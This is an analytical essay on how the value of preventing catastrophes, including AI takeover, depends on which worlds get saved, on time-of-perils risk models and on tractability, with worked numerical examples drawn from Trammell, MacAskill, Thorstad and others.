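In the economic models, the danger from AI is a feature of the technology. But how close a society comes to catastrophe also depends on its people, whose habits and institutions will shape whatever future they get. If a society needed saving because it was violent or reckless, its future may go badly even after someone saves it.

Trammell argued in *Which World Gets Saved* that averting a catastrophe is evidence about the world that was saved. A programme to prevent nuclear war makes a difference only if a war would have happened without it. If the programme does make a difference, the world was probably more prone to nuclear war than people had thought, which is a bad sign for its future. This is true even if nobody finds out that the programme worked.

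### Peaceful and violent worlds

Suppose that Trammell's peaceful and violent hypotheses about human psychology are equally likely, and that the future is worth 10 units if violence eventually dies out and 2 if people can never get it below, say, one world war a century. Suppose also that the risk of a civilisation-ending nuclear war is 1% in the peaceful world and 9% in the violent one.

An asteroid is equally likely to strike either world, so the world a deflection system saves has an expected value of 6. If a programme cuts the risk of nuclear war by the same proportion in both worlds, the world it saves is the violent one nine times out of ten and has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10, or 2.8. Removing a percentage point of nuclear risk is therefore worth less than half as much as removing a percentage point of asteroid risk. Preventing nuclear war could still be the better use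 of money, since there is far more nuclear risk to remove.

How a programme reduces risk also affects which worlds it saves. In the comments on the post, a reader recommended moral circle expansion, or persuading people to care about more kinds of beings. Trammell replied that this might also prevent wars, but only by succeeding in other ways first, so it would mostly save good worlds. A better warning system for missile launches, by contrast, could save a world without improving anyone's character. Trammell left open whether people should also treat their own decision to work on a risk as evidence about the future, a point on which causal and evidential decision theory disagree.

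### Well-run and badly-run worlds

MacAskill and Trammell later applied the argument to how well a society is run. They wrote for Forethought that worlds with high existential risk are probably "a shambles in other ways", and illustrated this with two equally likely worlds. In the well-run world, Flourishing is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%, compared with 1% and 38% in the badly run world. Averaged over both, Flourishing is 10% and the risk is 20%.

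Now suppose a catastrophe would have happened, but someone prevented it. Before anyone knew this, the chance of being in the badly-run world and facing a catastrophe was half of 38%, or 19%. The chance of being in the well-run world and facing one was half of 2%, or 1%. The saved world is therefore badly run with a probability of 19/20, or 95%, and its expected Flourishing is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%

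MacAskill and Trammell compare this with the 10% average and conclude that raising survival by one percentage point is worth about a fifth as much as it seemed. Half of the remaining value still comes from the well-run world, even though it accounts for only one rescue in twenty, because each of those rescues is worth 19 times as much as the others.

Their model defines F as the expected value given survival, which is a little higher than the 10% average because well-run worlds survive more often. The chance of being in a well-run world that survives is half of 98%, or 49%. For a badly run world it is half of 62%, or 31%. Well-run worlds therefore make up 61% of the survivors, and F is about 12%. The fall from 12% to 1.9% is just over sixfold.

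The difference between 10% and 12% also bears on a more hopeful argument. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that a civilisation that survives long enough to settle space is probably good at coordination, because avoiding many extinction risks requires it. That is a good reason to expect more of survivors in general, but the saved worlds would not have survived without help, so their survival is much weaker evidence that they are well run.

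MacAskill and Trammell chose their numbers to illustrate the argument, and less extreme numbers give a much smaller correction. Saved worlds would have an expected Flourishing of 5.5% if the two futures were worth 15% and 5% instead of 19% and 1%, or if the risks were 10% and 30% instead of 2% and 38%. With both changes, it would be 7.5%, a quarter below the average. A fivefold fall requires badly run worlds to be both far more dangerous and far less valuable than well-run ones.

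### Causes of takeover that reflect badly on a society

For AI, the size of the correction depends on why takeovers happen. Existing lists of AI risks help only partly. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind divide the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists loss of control to misaligned AI separately from the concentration of power among a few people. But both lists would put a takeover by misaligned AI in the same category whether society had taken every reasonable precaution or none.

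Weak institutions are probably the worst sign for a world's long-run future. Suppose a company releases a system that has failed its safety tests, and the government either doesn't know or can't do anything about it. If someone outside the company prevents the system from taking over, the same company and government will still be there afterwards. They may have a large say in who controls the resources of space and how people treat digital minds, and there is little reason to expect them to take more care over those decisions.

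Reckless racing is harder to interpret. Two companies might both prefer to slow down but keep going because neither trusts the other to stop. Their race would show that they can't make and enforce an agreement. That is a serious weakness, but it doesn't mean that either has bad values, and it might matter less once the race is over. If the leaders instead race because they want power for themselves, there is much more reason to worry about how they would use it.

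The technical difficulty of aligning AI is the weakest evidence about a society, since it is the same for every society. The table keeps MacAskill and Trammell's two equally likely kinds of society, with Flourishing at 19% and 1%, but varies that difficulty. The risks in the second and third rows are illustrative, and safety work is assumed to prevent the same share of takeovers everywhere.

| Difficulty of alignment | Risk if well run | Risk if badly run | Chance that a saved world is badly run | Expected Flourishing in saved worlds |
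|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful societies nearly always succeed | 2% | 38% | 95% | 1.9% |
| Care helps a lot but often fails | 20% | 60% | 75% | 5.5% |
| Care barely helps | 60% | 70% | 54% | 9.3% |

If alignment is so hard that even most careful societies fail, a world's needing to be saved is only weak evidence that its future is worth less. Someone who considers the three cases equally likely should expect saved worlds to have a Flourishing of about 6.9%, since most of the takeovers to prevent are in the harder cases. That is about 30% below the average, a much smaller correction than in MacAskill and Trammell's example.

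Takeovers that begin with deliberate sabotage may also reveal little about the society where they happen. Readers of Trammell's post discussed Steven Pinker's view that very few people want to cause as much harm as possible. If that is right, almost any large society will still contain someone who would give an AI hostile goals, and that person's values are a poor guide to everyone else's. The society's failure to keep a dangerous system away from such a person would be more worrying.

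One of those readers guessed in 2018 that careful analysis along these lines would shift attention from nuclear war towards AI. This seems right, because somebody usually has to choose to start a war, whereas AI could escape human control even if people tried hard to prevent it. AI safety should therefore get a smaller correction than preventing nuclear war, though recklessness could still cause enough takeovers to make the correction worth including.

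### How far present behaviour predicts the long run

A society that is badly run today may be well run in the distant future. Another reader of *Which World Gets Saved* objected that Trammell's example assumes a fixed human nature, when behaviour depends heavily on circumstances and culture. A leader who starts a nuclear war may be unlike most people, and later generations might find much better ways to prevent violence. The reader compared humanity to a child holding a gun. It would be wrong to leave the gun with the child on the grounds that any accident would prove the child was always going to be reckless.

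Trammell agreed that this was a good reason not to put much weight on the psychology example, but added that other facts, such as how technology develops, could link risk and value in the same way. The reader doubted this because, although physics limits what technology can do, people decide whether to use it well. The algorithmic ceiling may be an exception, since no reform can change it, but it would make saved worlds better than average.

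To see how much reform could matter, suppose each society in MacAskill and Trammell's example has a one in four chance of switching between well run and badly run before its long-run character settles. Expected Flourishing is then 14.5% for a society that is well run now and 5.5% for one that is badly run. A saved world has an expected Flourishing of about 6%, three times the original figure, while the average over both worlds is still 10%. If the chance were one in two, how well a society is run now would not help predict its Flourishing, and saved worlds would have the same expected Flourishing as the average.

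There is good evidence that forecasts become unreliable long before the periods that matter here. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied political and economic forecasts for 20 years and found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. Even projections of population and climate rarely go beyond 80 to 130 years. On this evidence, knowing the quality of a government today would help very little in predicting what a civilisation will be like in a million years.

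But forecasts fail because things keep changing, and advanced AI might let people stop some of those changes. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats it as an important question how likely events in our lifetimes are to have very long-lasting effects. If a small group could use AI to make its rule permanent soon after a narrow escape, a badly run society would have little time to improve, and a one in four chance of reform might be too high an estimate. The pessimistic argument is therefore strongest for people who expect the character of the future to be settled soon.

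A reader pointed out that much of the risk of catastrophe comes from accidents, which don't seem to show that people are violent. In the nuclear example, if half of the total risk comes from accidents that are equally likely in both worlds, the total risk is 3% in the peaceful world and 7% in the violent one, and the expected value of a saved world rises from 2.8 to 4.4. Trammell replied that preventing nuclear war would still disproportionately save violent worlds as long as any of the work was aimed at deliberate attacks, but he accepted that the difference between preventing nuclear war and deflecting asteroids might be small in this respect.

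A takeover by misaligned AI would nearly always be an accident in this sense, since hardly anyone wants one, but an accident can still be a sign of carelessness. A society that loses control of AI after ignoring warnings for years has shown that it handles dangerous technology badly, even if its people are kind and peaceful.

The value of the long-run future may also depend mostly on things that have little to do with the risk of takeover. Brauner and Grosse-Holz emphasise what future people will care about after more time to think, and whether they will care at all about the welfare of powerless beings, such as digital minds that work for them. A competent, cautious government could keep AI under control and still treat such minds terribly, while a chaotic democracy could come close to disaster and later treat them well. The more the future's value depends on such things, the closer the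 adjustment factor is to 1.

Lukas Gloor, who has written about priorities for people most concerned with suffering, commented on *Which World Gets Saved* in 2022. Gloor had used its reasoning in many places but was not sure it had ever led to a useful conclusion, perhaps because the effects of new technologies are so hard to predict.

### Leaving the decision to survivors

Humanity can decide later what to do with the future only if it survives. A saved world in poor condition might therefore be worth more than it looks, because its people could still reform it. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* considers an extreme version of this argument, in which people who are unsure whether humanity's future will be good keep civilisation going for now, on the grounds that their descendants could always end it.

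Brauner and Grosse-Holz examine the less drastic choice of whether to settle space. Future people might make this choice better than we could because they had better values, knew more about what settlement would be like, or were more willing and able to act together on moral grounds. But if they concluded that settlement would be bad, they would have to give up large economic gains and stop every group that wanted to go anyway, so small improvements in these areas would not be enough to prevent it.

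Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled this and found an option value of 0.07 if the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9. They regard the option as a real but fairly moderate benefit of avoiding extinction, because most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would not use the option well.

This objection is especially serious for badly-run worlds, which would probably be better run if their people could reflect carefully and agree to change course. Suppose the option of changing course raises Flourishing from 19% to 29% in MacAskill and Trammell's well-run world but leaves it at 1% in the badly-run one. The average over both worlds rises from 10% to 15%, while the expected Flourishing of a saved world rises only from 1.9% to 2.4%. The option raises both figures but widens the gap between them.

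The option may also be lost if people settle space before thinking carefully about how to use it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes Anthony DiGiovanni's point that the distances between settlements could then make agreement very difficult. One reader added that people could also use the option to do harm. Another did not trust humanity to choose as that reader would, because many people believe in severe retribution or would accept enormous suffering for other benefits.

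Gloor, whom the post also quotes, sees more value in the option. Future people will know more, and even a careful society will have some dangers left to reduce. Survivors of a badly-run world could also improve it without being perfectly wise, since ordinary reform requires much less than agreeing to end civilisation or abandon space. But the chance of such reform is already part of the expected value of a badly-run world's future, so anyone who has counted it there should not add option value again.

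### When saving a world does harm

If badly run futures are worse than nothing, saving a world can have negative expected value even though the average future is good. Suppose that in the nuclear example the violent future is worth −2 instead of 2. The average future is then worth 4, so deflecting an asteroid is still clearly good. But the expected value of a world that escapes nuclear war is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8. Trammell suggested that the risk of war would then act like a fuse, tending to end worlds before they produce futures that are worse than nothing.

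A small change to MacAskill and Trammell's example produces the same result. If Flourishing in the badly-run world is below −1%, a saved world has negative expected value, while the average over both worlds is still close to 9%. In a footnote, they accept that this could happen on some moral views, because worlds with high existential risk may also have a higher risk of terrible threats or of suffering on an astronomical scale.

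This conclusion holds only if the catastrophe leaves something better than the future it prevents. Nuclear war might leave an empty planet, but an AI takeover might leave an AI that spreads through space and creates suffering. If the badly run future is worth −2% and a takeover −3%, preventing the takeover still gains 1%. Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly argue about extinction that someone who expects human settlement of space to go badly should probably expect settlement by aliens or another species to go worse, because they would share fewer of our values.

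Brauner and Grosse-Holz also think that only people who give much more weight to preventing bad things than to creating good ones should expect a human future to be negative overall. Future people may not want what we would want after careful thought, but they are very unlikely to want exactly the opposite. Terrible outcomes are more likely to come about as side effects. For example, people built factory farms to get meat, not to hurt animals. This argument is more reassuring about the average future than about badly run worlds, where powerful people may be more careless about side effects.

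*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* recommends putting some effort into improving the futures in which humanity survives. It does not recommend making extinction more likely. This could also affect which AI safety methods people choose. One of the 2018 readers thought Trammell's argument counted against approaches that might produce "almost aligned" AI, which might keep people alive while getting something else they care about badly wrong.

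Some people think nobody can tell whether the long-run future will be good or bad. *Axiological Cluelessness* shows that if any good future is as likely as an equally bad one, the expected value of the long-run future is zero. Preventing extinction is then worth roughly the lives of the people it would have killed, and some global health charities do more good for the same money. If the average is zero, a programme's long-run benefit comes entirely from the covariance between the future's value and the risk the programme removes, so even a weak correlation could determine whether the programme does good or harm. But people who knew nothing about the long-run future would have no reason to expect a correlation in either direction.

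People who agree about what would happen in a saved world can still disagree about whether it was worth saving. Suppose the badly-run world's Flourishing of 1% consists of good things worth 3% and suffering worth −2%. Someone who counts suffering twice as heavily would value that world at −1%. For them, the expected value of a saved world is zero even if the well-run world contains no suffering and is still worth 19%.

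## Dangers that remain after one catastrophe is averted

A world saved from one catastrophe can still lose its future to another. People might prevent an AI takeover in one decade and lose everything to an engineered pandemic in the next. MacAskill and Trammell's formula leaves out this later risk, but saved worlds may be less likely than others to survive later centuries. If whatever makes this century dangerous also makes later ones dangerous, safety work will mostly save worlds with short futures, even if life there is as good as anywhere else.

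### A future with constant risk

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The risk of extinction in each century is also the same, r, and nothing of value follows extinction. Humanity has a probability of 1 − r of surviving one century, (1 − r)² of surviving two, and so on, so the expected value of the future is

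v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999v.

If people remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later risk unchanged, they have an f × r probability of preventing an extinction. If they do prevent one, humanity gets this century, worth v, and then a future worth v(1 − r)/r, for a total of v/r. The expected gain is therefore f × r × v/r, or fv.

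The benefit of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving it from 20% to 10% does exactly as much good as halving it from 2% to 1%, because halving a higher risk is more likely to prevent extinction, but the expected future afterward is proportionally shorter. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only v. Removing a fixed amount of risk instead gains that amount multiplied by v/r, which is larger when the risk r is low. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%.

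### Where the catastrophes are and where the value is

Nobody knows r, the extinction risk per century. Suppose it is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%, and a programme would reduce this century's risk by 0.05 percentage points in either case. If v is the value of one century, the programme gains 0.0025v in the dangerous world and 0.5v in the safe one, so the safe world accounts for 99.5% of the expected benefit. But extinction this century is 200 times as likely in the dangerous world, so that world accounts for 99.5% of the extinction risk that people might prevent.

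A programme that removes a tenth of the risk in each world removes 2 percentage points in the dangerous world, where surviving this century is worth 5v, and 0.01 points in the safe world, where it is worth 1,000v. The average value of survival across both worlds is about 500v, but the expected value of a saved world is only about 10v, because most of the worlds saved are dangerous ones. The adjustment factor is 0.02, so the simple product of average risk reduction and average value is fifty times too high. MacAskill and Trammell's example of badly-run worlds gave a fivefold correction, and it had to assume that people in dangerous worlds would make worse use of the future.

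The size of the adjustment depends on how much r could vary. If the two possible values of r were 20% and 10%, the adjustment factor would be 0.89.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's work on biological weapons. They assumed that humanity would last about a million years if such weapons did not destroy it. Thorstad instead assumes a total extinction risk of 20% a century, so even if humanity escaped a pandemic, something else would probably destroy it within a few centuries. This raises their lowest cost range from $0.125–$5 per life-year to $50–$200, or to $250–$1,000 if the programme reduces biological risk only in this century. Thorstad's benchmark for good global health programmes is about $100 per life-year.

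### Why pessimism can weaken the case for reducing risk

People who work on existential risk often point out how high it is. Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that, unless the danger is temporary, estimates this high make it harder to show that reducing risk has astronomical value, because they imply a shorter future. Pessimists and optimists about risk may therefore have been strengthening each other's case. However, Thorstad acknowledges that a low risk may also be harder to reduce.

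If each century is better than the last, reducing risk is more valuable, but assuming a high level of risk also lowers that value by more. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the value of a century grows in proportion to time, its square or its cube. Growth is roughly cubic in Tarsney's model of space settlement.

| Growth in value | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
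|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

If value grows cubically over time, cutting risk by the same proportion is worth over a million times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%. This is because most of the value lies in distant centuries, which a dangerous world will almost certainly never reach.

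Longer-lasting protection helps less than one might expect. If the risk were 20% a century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century would add only five-ninths of v, the value of one century. Cutting it by 90% would add 45v, but the remaining risk of 2% a century would still end civilisation after about 50 centuries on average.

A very long future requires much greater safety than that. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Today's generation may be able to make its own century safer, but it has little control over the risks people will face a million years from now.

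### The time of perils

According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. This is the main way to explain how humanity could face high risk now and still have a long future. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that many civilisations discover how to destroy themselves and only some learn to limit their new powers in time.

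Suppose the risk is r in each of the next N centuries and q in every century after that. In *High risk, low reward*, the gain from removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then

fv × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q

The part before the plus sign is the value gained during the dangerous centuries, which cannot exceed v. The rest is the value gained from a better chance of reaching safety. The table shows the gain from removing a tenth of this century's risk when r is 20%.

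| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Reducing risk is very valuable only if the danger ends soon and later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend a great deal on surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and may do better to enjoy the time left.

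Pessimism about the present can strengthen the case for safety work if the danger is brief. If the danger lasts one century, the gain from cutting that century's risk by a given fraction rises in proportion to r, the risk per century, as people usually assume. If it lasts longer, a higher r also makes humanity less likely to survive the remaining dangerous centuries. The gain from reaching safety then peaks when r equals 1/N, where N is the number of dangerous centuries, so the peak is at 50% for two centuries and 10% for ten.

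The hypothesis also depends on how present risk correlates with later risk. In the constant-risk model, a world that is dangerous now stays dangerous. But if advanced AI causes high risk now and low risk later, the worlds that are most dangerous today could have the longest futures.

Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the first, advanced AI creates a 20% risk this century but then protects humanity so well that later risk is 0.1% a century. In the second, AI progress stalls, and the risk is 5% this century and 1% in each later one. Surviving this century is worth 1,000v in the first world and 100v in the second. For a programme that removes a tenth of this century's risk in each world, the adjustment factor is about 1.5. If the two worlds' later risks were swapped, the factor would be about 0.5.

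The hypothesis can dominate the calculation even if it is probably false. Suppose the risk this century is 20%, with a 10% chance that it then drops to 0.01% and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 20v, compared with 0.1v if the risk is certain to stay at 20%. Almost all the benefit comes from the 10% chance that the risk drops. This assumes that the present risk is equally high whether or not it later drops. If a drop were likely only in worlds that are already fairly safe, the benefit would be smaller.

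### Wisdom and wealth as routes to safety

Sagan thought humanity would become safe once its wisdom caught up with its power. Ord develops this idea by comparing humanity to a young person, and suggests it could become more patient, prudent and united as it matures. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how such virtues would reduce risk fast enough or far enough. If a country with 5% of the world's population started to care about everyone in the world equally, it would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction, but the case for astronomical value requires risk to fall by much more than a factor of 20.

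Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that people put more of their labour and research into safety as they get richer, for much the same reasons as in Jones's models. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk may rise for a while but then falls towards zero.

Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of danger. Most people who expect high risk worry about new technologies, which safety research can also create. For instance, a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also depends on societies spending the optimal amount on safety, but each country would prefer to let others pay. The economic argument therefore gives a reason to expect some fall in risk, but only weak support for a fall of several orders of magnitude within a few centuries.

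### Aligned AI as protection

Thorstad leaves aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils, for example by giving one body enough control to manage every other threat. Bernard examines this argument in *Charting the precipice* (2023), written for Rethink Priorities. On this view, an AI that shared human goals could stop people from building misaligned AI, defend against engineered diseases and help humanity settle space. Bernard quotes one supporter who thinks civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach a robustly safe state of this kind.

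Some of the danger from AI could also be temporary. Nuclear weapons remain a threat for as long as they exist, but if the main risk from AI comes from handing power to the first systems that could overpower humanity, people may face that risk only once.

Lasting safety requires much more than one successful handover. Bernard points out that aligned AI would have to be able to deal with every other serious threat. If biological attack became much easier than defence, AI might have to stop anyone from making such weapons, which could require more surveillance than people would accept. Wars between major powers might be even harder to prevent, and AI could make them more likely by speeding up arms races. Developers might also have to give up some capability to keep a system aligned, leaving it less able to protect against these threats.

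The AI would then have to stay aligned through every later version. Merely doing what its owners wanted would not be enough if terrorists or would-be dictators got hold of it. The AI would also need to notice dangers that nobody has yet imagined, including any from technologies that AI helped to invent. Thorstad similarly argues, without relying on AI, that if technology caused today's danger, we should expect more powerful technology to cause more unless people learn to manage it.

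A high algorithmic ceiling could lower or raise later risk. It would let aligned AI detect and block more threats, so high-ceiling worlds would have longer futures as well as richer ones. It could also make new weapons easier to design and harder to control. The net effect depends on whether defenders gain more than attackers and whether they get powerful AI first.

Bernard divides the case that reducing AI risk is overwhelmingly valuable into 18 premises, covering the danger now, later safety, the quality of the future and moral theory. If the premises were independent and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.56%. At 50% each, it would be 0.00038%. Bernard gives these figures only as illustrations and warns that the premises are correlated and may not all be necessary. For example, an AI that could solve other existential risks could probably also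 stop misaligned AI.

Many premises in the case for overwhelming value, such as the claim that digital minds matter, are not about safety. Five others concern what must go right for risk to stay low after people build aligned AI. At 75% each, the chance that all five hold is 24% if they are independent and up to 75% if they are closely linked. Someone could reasonably choose much lower figures. Even so, only part of the doubt about the whole case should count as doubt about later safety.

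### Safety in space

Space settlement could protect humanity the way storing copies in several places protects a file. If five settlements each faced an independent 20% risk of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all five would be only 0.032%. But if 2 percentage points of that risk came from something that would destroy every settlement at once, adding more settlements could not bring the chance of losing them all below 2%.

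Settling a second planet would help protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession. But Ord estimates that all natural risks this century come to about one in 10,000, a tiny part of the total existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI able to take over the Earth. People who made a deadly pathogen could also send it to other planets.

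Settlements around different stars would be better protected by the distance between them. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that, if nothing travels faster than light, settlements many light-years apart could have years to prepare for a spreading disaster. *High risk, low reward* accepts this but replies that such settlements are many millennia away, too late to end a time of perils that has to be short. Faster expansion, perhaps with help from AI, would weaken that reply. But it would also spread the technology for making weapons, and some critics of space settlement expect it to cause wars.

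The speed of expansion matters even if distance provides safety. In Tarsney's cubic growth model, existential risk research is a better choice than public health if the extinction risk is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad slows the expansion by assuming that each colony takes a thousand years to mature before its people set out for the next star, about five light-years away. That threshold then falls to about 0.15% a century.

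### More than one period of danger

Humanity might also survive this time of perils and later enter another. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, another Rethink Priorities report, extends the simple model to let both risk and value change from year to year. Periods of unusually high risk are called great filters, and the time of perils is the case with only one.

In one example, the risk of extinction is about 0.22% a year for a century, or 20% in total, and then 0.01% a year for the rest of a 10,000-year future. An action that halves the risk for the next five years is worth 28.6 years of life in a world like today's. If the risk stayed at 0.22% a year after the first century, the same action would be worth about 2.5 years.

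The table gives some of Muñoz Morán's results for a much smaller action, which removes 0.01% of the existing risk for five years. The gains are again measured in years of today's world. In the last column, value grows rapidly and then levels off at a high limit.

| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Cubic growth | Growth up to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Slowly falling | 0.0005 | 0.56 | 203 |
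| One great filter | 0.0089 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 44,100 | 6,990 |

The time of perils matters far more if the value of each year grows over time. Compared with constant risk, a single filter makes the action about 18 times as valuable if every year is equally good, and about 160,000 times as valuable if value grows cubically. A gradual fall in risk, at the rate Muñoz Morán chose, makes much less difference than a sharp drop after one century.

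A second filter lowers the value of the action by only about a fifth, as expected if humanity has roughly an 80% chance of surviving it. Many filters would matter more, since humanity would have an 11% chance of surviving ten more at 80% each.

The loss is greater if the same worlds tend to fail every filter. Suppose half of all worlds have a 2% risk at each filter and half have a 38% risk, as in MacAskill and Trammell's example of well-run and badly-run worlds. Five more filters follow this one. Worlds have on average about a 50% chance of surviving all five, but a world that would have failed the present filter without help has only a 13% chance. Saved worlds would then be worth about a quarter of the average, even if all surviving societies had equally good futures.

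Muñoz Morán also varied how long the protection lasts. If value is constant and there is one great filter, protection for 50 years is worth about ten times as much as protection for five. Extending it to 500 years only doubles the value, since most of the extra years come after the danger has passed. Protection for 2,000 years is worth more with two filters than with one, presumably because it also helps with the later one. Muñoz Morán thinks few actions could reduce risk for more than about 50 years. An aligned AI that kept its goals would be an important exception.

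### Whether averting extinction mostly leads to modest futures

In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo (2024) accepts that the expected value of the future is astronomical but denies that preventing extinction in the next few decades would secure much of that value. Such work makes worthless futures less likely, but Grilo expects most of that probability to move to futures that are only slightly better, such as one where the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049. Similarly, a pen that disappeared from a desk ten minutes ago could in principle be as far away as light can travel in that time, but it is much more likely to be somewhere in the house.

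In a discussion below the essay, Cotton-Barratt asked readers to imagine a new risk with a 1% chance of ending the universe at once and no other effects. This risk would lower the expected value of the future by 1%, so removing it must raise that value by the same amount. Grilo agreed with the arithmetic but thought removing such a risk would be practically impossible, because risks are harder to reduce the briefer and more severe they are.

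Cotton-Barratt then gave the example of childbirth. Being born takes about 0.0001% of a person's life, yet medical care at birth can change life expectancy by far more than that. Grilo replied that the mismatch is much greater for humanity, since preventing extinction over the next year directly affects only about one part in 10⁴³ of the future's expected value.

A reader named Larks compared advanced AI to a single bullet. Stopping the bullet could take a thousandth of a second and give its target another 50 years of life. Grilo answered that somebody with a bullet 25 centimetres from their head has a very short life expectancy, and that if humanity is in the same position, the expected value of its future may not be astronomical. But the target's life expectancy is short only because of the bullet. The value of stopping it depends on how long the person would live afterwards, which depends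 on whether anyone is going to shoot again.

Grilo's other main argument is that nobody has measured an intervention's effects on welfare lasting more than a few centuries. Cotton-Barratt replied that people are very bad at measuring effects over such periods, and suggested conservation as a likely exception, since a species saved from extinction now might survive indefinitely. Grilo doubted that this would permanently increase welfare. The lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt that new institutions or changes in values will have lasting effects, since later events can undo them. It is a weaker objection to preventing extinction, because people can live in later centuries only if humanity survives this one.

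The chance of reaching the distant future is the chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the next, and so on. Raising the chance of surviving this century therefore raises the chance of reaching the distant future in proportion, unless the worlds that people save are less likely to survive later centuries. In the constant-risk model, for example, if r is equally likely to be 20% or one in a million per century, the average value of surviving this century is about 500,000v. But if a programme removes the same share of risk in both worlds, the expected value of a saved world is only about 10v. Lowering the risk in the safe world further would raise the average without limit, but the expected value of a saved world would stay at about 10v. So Grilo could be right that the future is astronomically valuable, even if most rescues lead to modest futures.

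Cotton-Barratt's imaginary risk avoids this problem because it is equally likely in both worlds and provides no information about later danger. If AI posed a separate, one-off risk of 10% in each world, removing a tenth of it would gain about 5,000v, compared with 0.1v from removing a tenth of the continuing risk.

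## Where safety work can lower the risk most

In the general formula, a dangerous world adds to a programme's benefit only if the programme reduces the danger. Whether it does depends on tractability, meaning how much a given amount of effort changes the outcome.

### Safe anyway, doomed anyway and in between

In *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, a talk on AI governance, Garfinkel describes three situations humanity could be in. In a bumper scenario, AI turns out safe whatever people do. In a waterfall scenario, catastrophe happens whatever they do. In a tightrope scenario, the outcome depends on how well they act. Garfinkel advises people who work on these risks to plan mostly for a tightrope scenario, even if they don't think it very likely.

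Suppose that keeping AI under control takes a fixed but unknown amount of safety work. An extra year of research prevents a takeover only if the amount needed is more than people would have done without that year, but no more than they do with it. The extra year makes no difference if the amount needed is half of what they would have done anyway, because they were already safe, or a hundred times as much, because they would still fall far short.

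The table shows the effect of a programme that raises the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a tenth. The last column instead shows the effect of a programme that removes a tenth of the risk at every level.

| Risk of takeover without the programme | Points removed if the odds of success rise by a tenth | Points removed by a proportional cut |
|---|---|---|
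| 1% | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 9.9 |

For a small improvement in the odds, the risk removed is roughly proportional to r(1 − r), where r is the risk. As alignment gets harder, this reduction rises from almost nothing where AI is safe anyway, peaks where the risk is 50%, and falls back to almost nothing where humanity is doomed anyway. Assuming instead that safety work cuts the risk by a fixed proportion gives nearly the same results when the risk is low, but greatly overestimates the reduction when the risk is high.

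Risk here means the chance of takeover within one world, where the facts about AI, such as how hard alignment is, are fixed. Two people who both put the overall chance of takeover at 50% can therefore disagree completely about whether safety work is useful. One may think alignment is difficult but achievable, and expect extra work to lower the risk by 2.4 percentage points. The other may be sure that alignment is either trivial or impossible, without knowing which, and expect extra work to make almost no difference.

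### Where high-capability worlds fall on the curve

In the two-world example, where the risk is 30% in the high-capability world and 5% in the low-capability world, a programme that raises the odds of success by a tenth in both has an adjustment factor of 1.52, close to the 1.58 for proportional cuts in risk. If the risk in the high-capability world were 95%, the factor would be about 1, because the programme would reduce risk by roughly the same small amount in both worlds. At 99%, the factor would be 0.49. The optimistic argument therefore works only if the risk in high-capability worlds is high but not close to 100%.

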